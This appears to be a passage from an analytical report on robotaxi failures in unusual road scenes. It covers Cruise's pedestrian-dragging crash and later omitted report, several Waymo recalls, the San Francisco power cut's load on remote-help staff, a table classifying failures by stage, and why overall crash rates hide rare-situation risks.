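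In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the robotaxi started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. A technical review commissioned for Cruise found that the software had briefly detected her legs but had not classified or tracked them.

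This case also shows that early reports can be unreliable. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Anyone classifying the crash based on those reports would have thought that the car stopped correctly.

In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle, partly across another lane. The cars detected the pickup but, by Waymo's account, wrongly predicted its movement because it was pointing in a different direction from the tow truck. A recall followed, which NHTSA acknowledged in *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024). Every car in a robotaxi fleet can share the same weakness, so several can make the same mistake in succession. Human drivers might also misjudge such an odd vehicle, but they would be less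 likely to repeat each other's exact mistake.

An empty Waymo car drove into a utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. Waymo found that the software had underestimated the damage that hitting the pole would cause. The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and concerns both the software and the map.

Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after minor collisions with barriers such as gates and chains (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). A car might fail to detect a thin chain, or detect it and treat it as harmless, and it is unclear from the public description of the defect which happened. Waymo filed the recall in May 2025 but had begun replacing the software in November 2024, so the date of a recall can be a poor guide to when the cars were at risk.

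### When many cars ask for help at once

Successful requests for remote help usually leave no official record, so recalls and crash reports make cars look worse at handling unusual scenes than they are. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 was a rare case where both successes and failures became visible. It put out traffic signals across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic.

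Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and it blamed the delays on a sudden rise in these requests. It did not say how many crossings had needed help, but the total is good evidence that its cars usually recognised a dark signal and could get past it.

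The same event shows why a company can't plan its staffing from the average number of alarms. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a help request once every two hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. About eight staff would be busy at any time. If a power cut made every car send a request once every ten minutes, the company would need 100. Unusual events such as floods and power cuts affect many cars at once, so the staff are most likely to be overloaded during those events.

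### The stage at which each car failed

The table sorts the cases by whether the car failed to notice what mattered, noticed it too late, or noticed it and responded wrongly.

| Case | Unusual condition | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, nine crashes | Glare, fog, dust | Not noticed, or noticed too late |
| Tesla, two cars stopped in traffic | Not public | Unknown |
| Waymo, Phoenix, April 2026 | Ramp closure signs | Not noticed |
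| Waymo, Bay Area, May 2026 | Lane closed by cones | Unknown |
| Waymo, autumn 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Unknown |
| Waymo, rolling roadblock | Police holding traffic back | Unknown |
| Waymo, barriers | Gates and chains | Unknown |
| Waymo, San Antonio | Flooded road | Noticed but handled wrongly |
| Waymo, directed traffic | Officer hidden from view | Noticed but handled wrongly |
| Waymo, school buses | None | Noticed but handled wrongly |
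| Waymo, towed pickup | Truck pulled backwards at an angle | Noticed but handled wrongly |
| Waymo, utility pole | Pole in an alley | Noticed but handled wrongly |
| Waymo, power cut | Dark signals | Noticed, but help came too slowly |
| Cruise | Person under the car | Collision noticed but handled wrongly; person not noticed |
| Uber | Person with a bicycle away from a crossing | Noticed but handled wrongly |

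In seven of the 15 cases, the car detected at least part of what mattered but still responded wrongly. An additional novelty alarm would have helped only if it had led to a safer response. It could plausibly have done so in the Uber case, where the system's labels kept changing, and in the case of the oddly angled pickup, by making the car slow down early. It is less likely to have helped in the flood case, because the car already had the relevant warning and drove on.

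These seven cases do not show that poor responses are more common than missed detections on the road. Companies write the recall reports, and they can more easily explain a fault when the car's logs show that it detected the object. If a car misses an object and no incident follows, there may be no record. Most of the cases also involve Waymo, which owns its fleet and can examine every trip, so its failures may be easier to trace than those of other companies.

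### Crash rates and unusual scenes

A car can appear in the official crash record even if it noticed the hazard promptly. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall parked car, and that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car reacted faster than most people would have, but a simple count of crashes would not distinguish this one from a crash in which the car never braked.

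Waymo's broader defence is that its cars crash less often than human drivers. Rivers cites the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. In an earlier comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare even over that distance. The researchers worked for Waymo, but the company had to report the crashes to NHTSA, which makes it harder to leave any out.

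The comparison by Kusano and colleagues is much better evidence about ordinary safety than a list of recalls, because it includes the miles on which nothing went wrong. But it covers only surface streets, not the freeways where cars later entered closed lanes.

An overall crash rate also gives little information about rare situations. Suppose one mile in 10,000 includes a closed lane, and a car is 100 times as likely to crash on that mile as on any other. Its overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%, far too little to notice in the published figures, even though road workers in the closed lane would face a hundredfold risk.

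A company could directly compare its cars with human drivers in some unusual situations. Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. A similar comparison for closed lanes would require knowing how many Waymo's cars encountered and how many they entered, along with the same two figures for human drivers on those roads.
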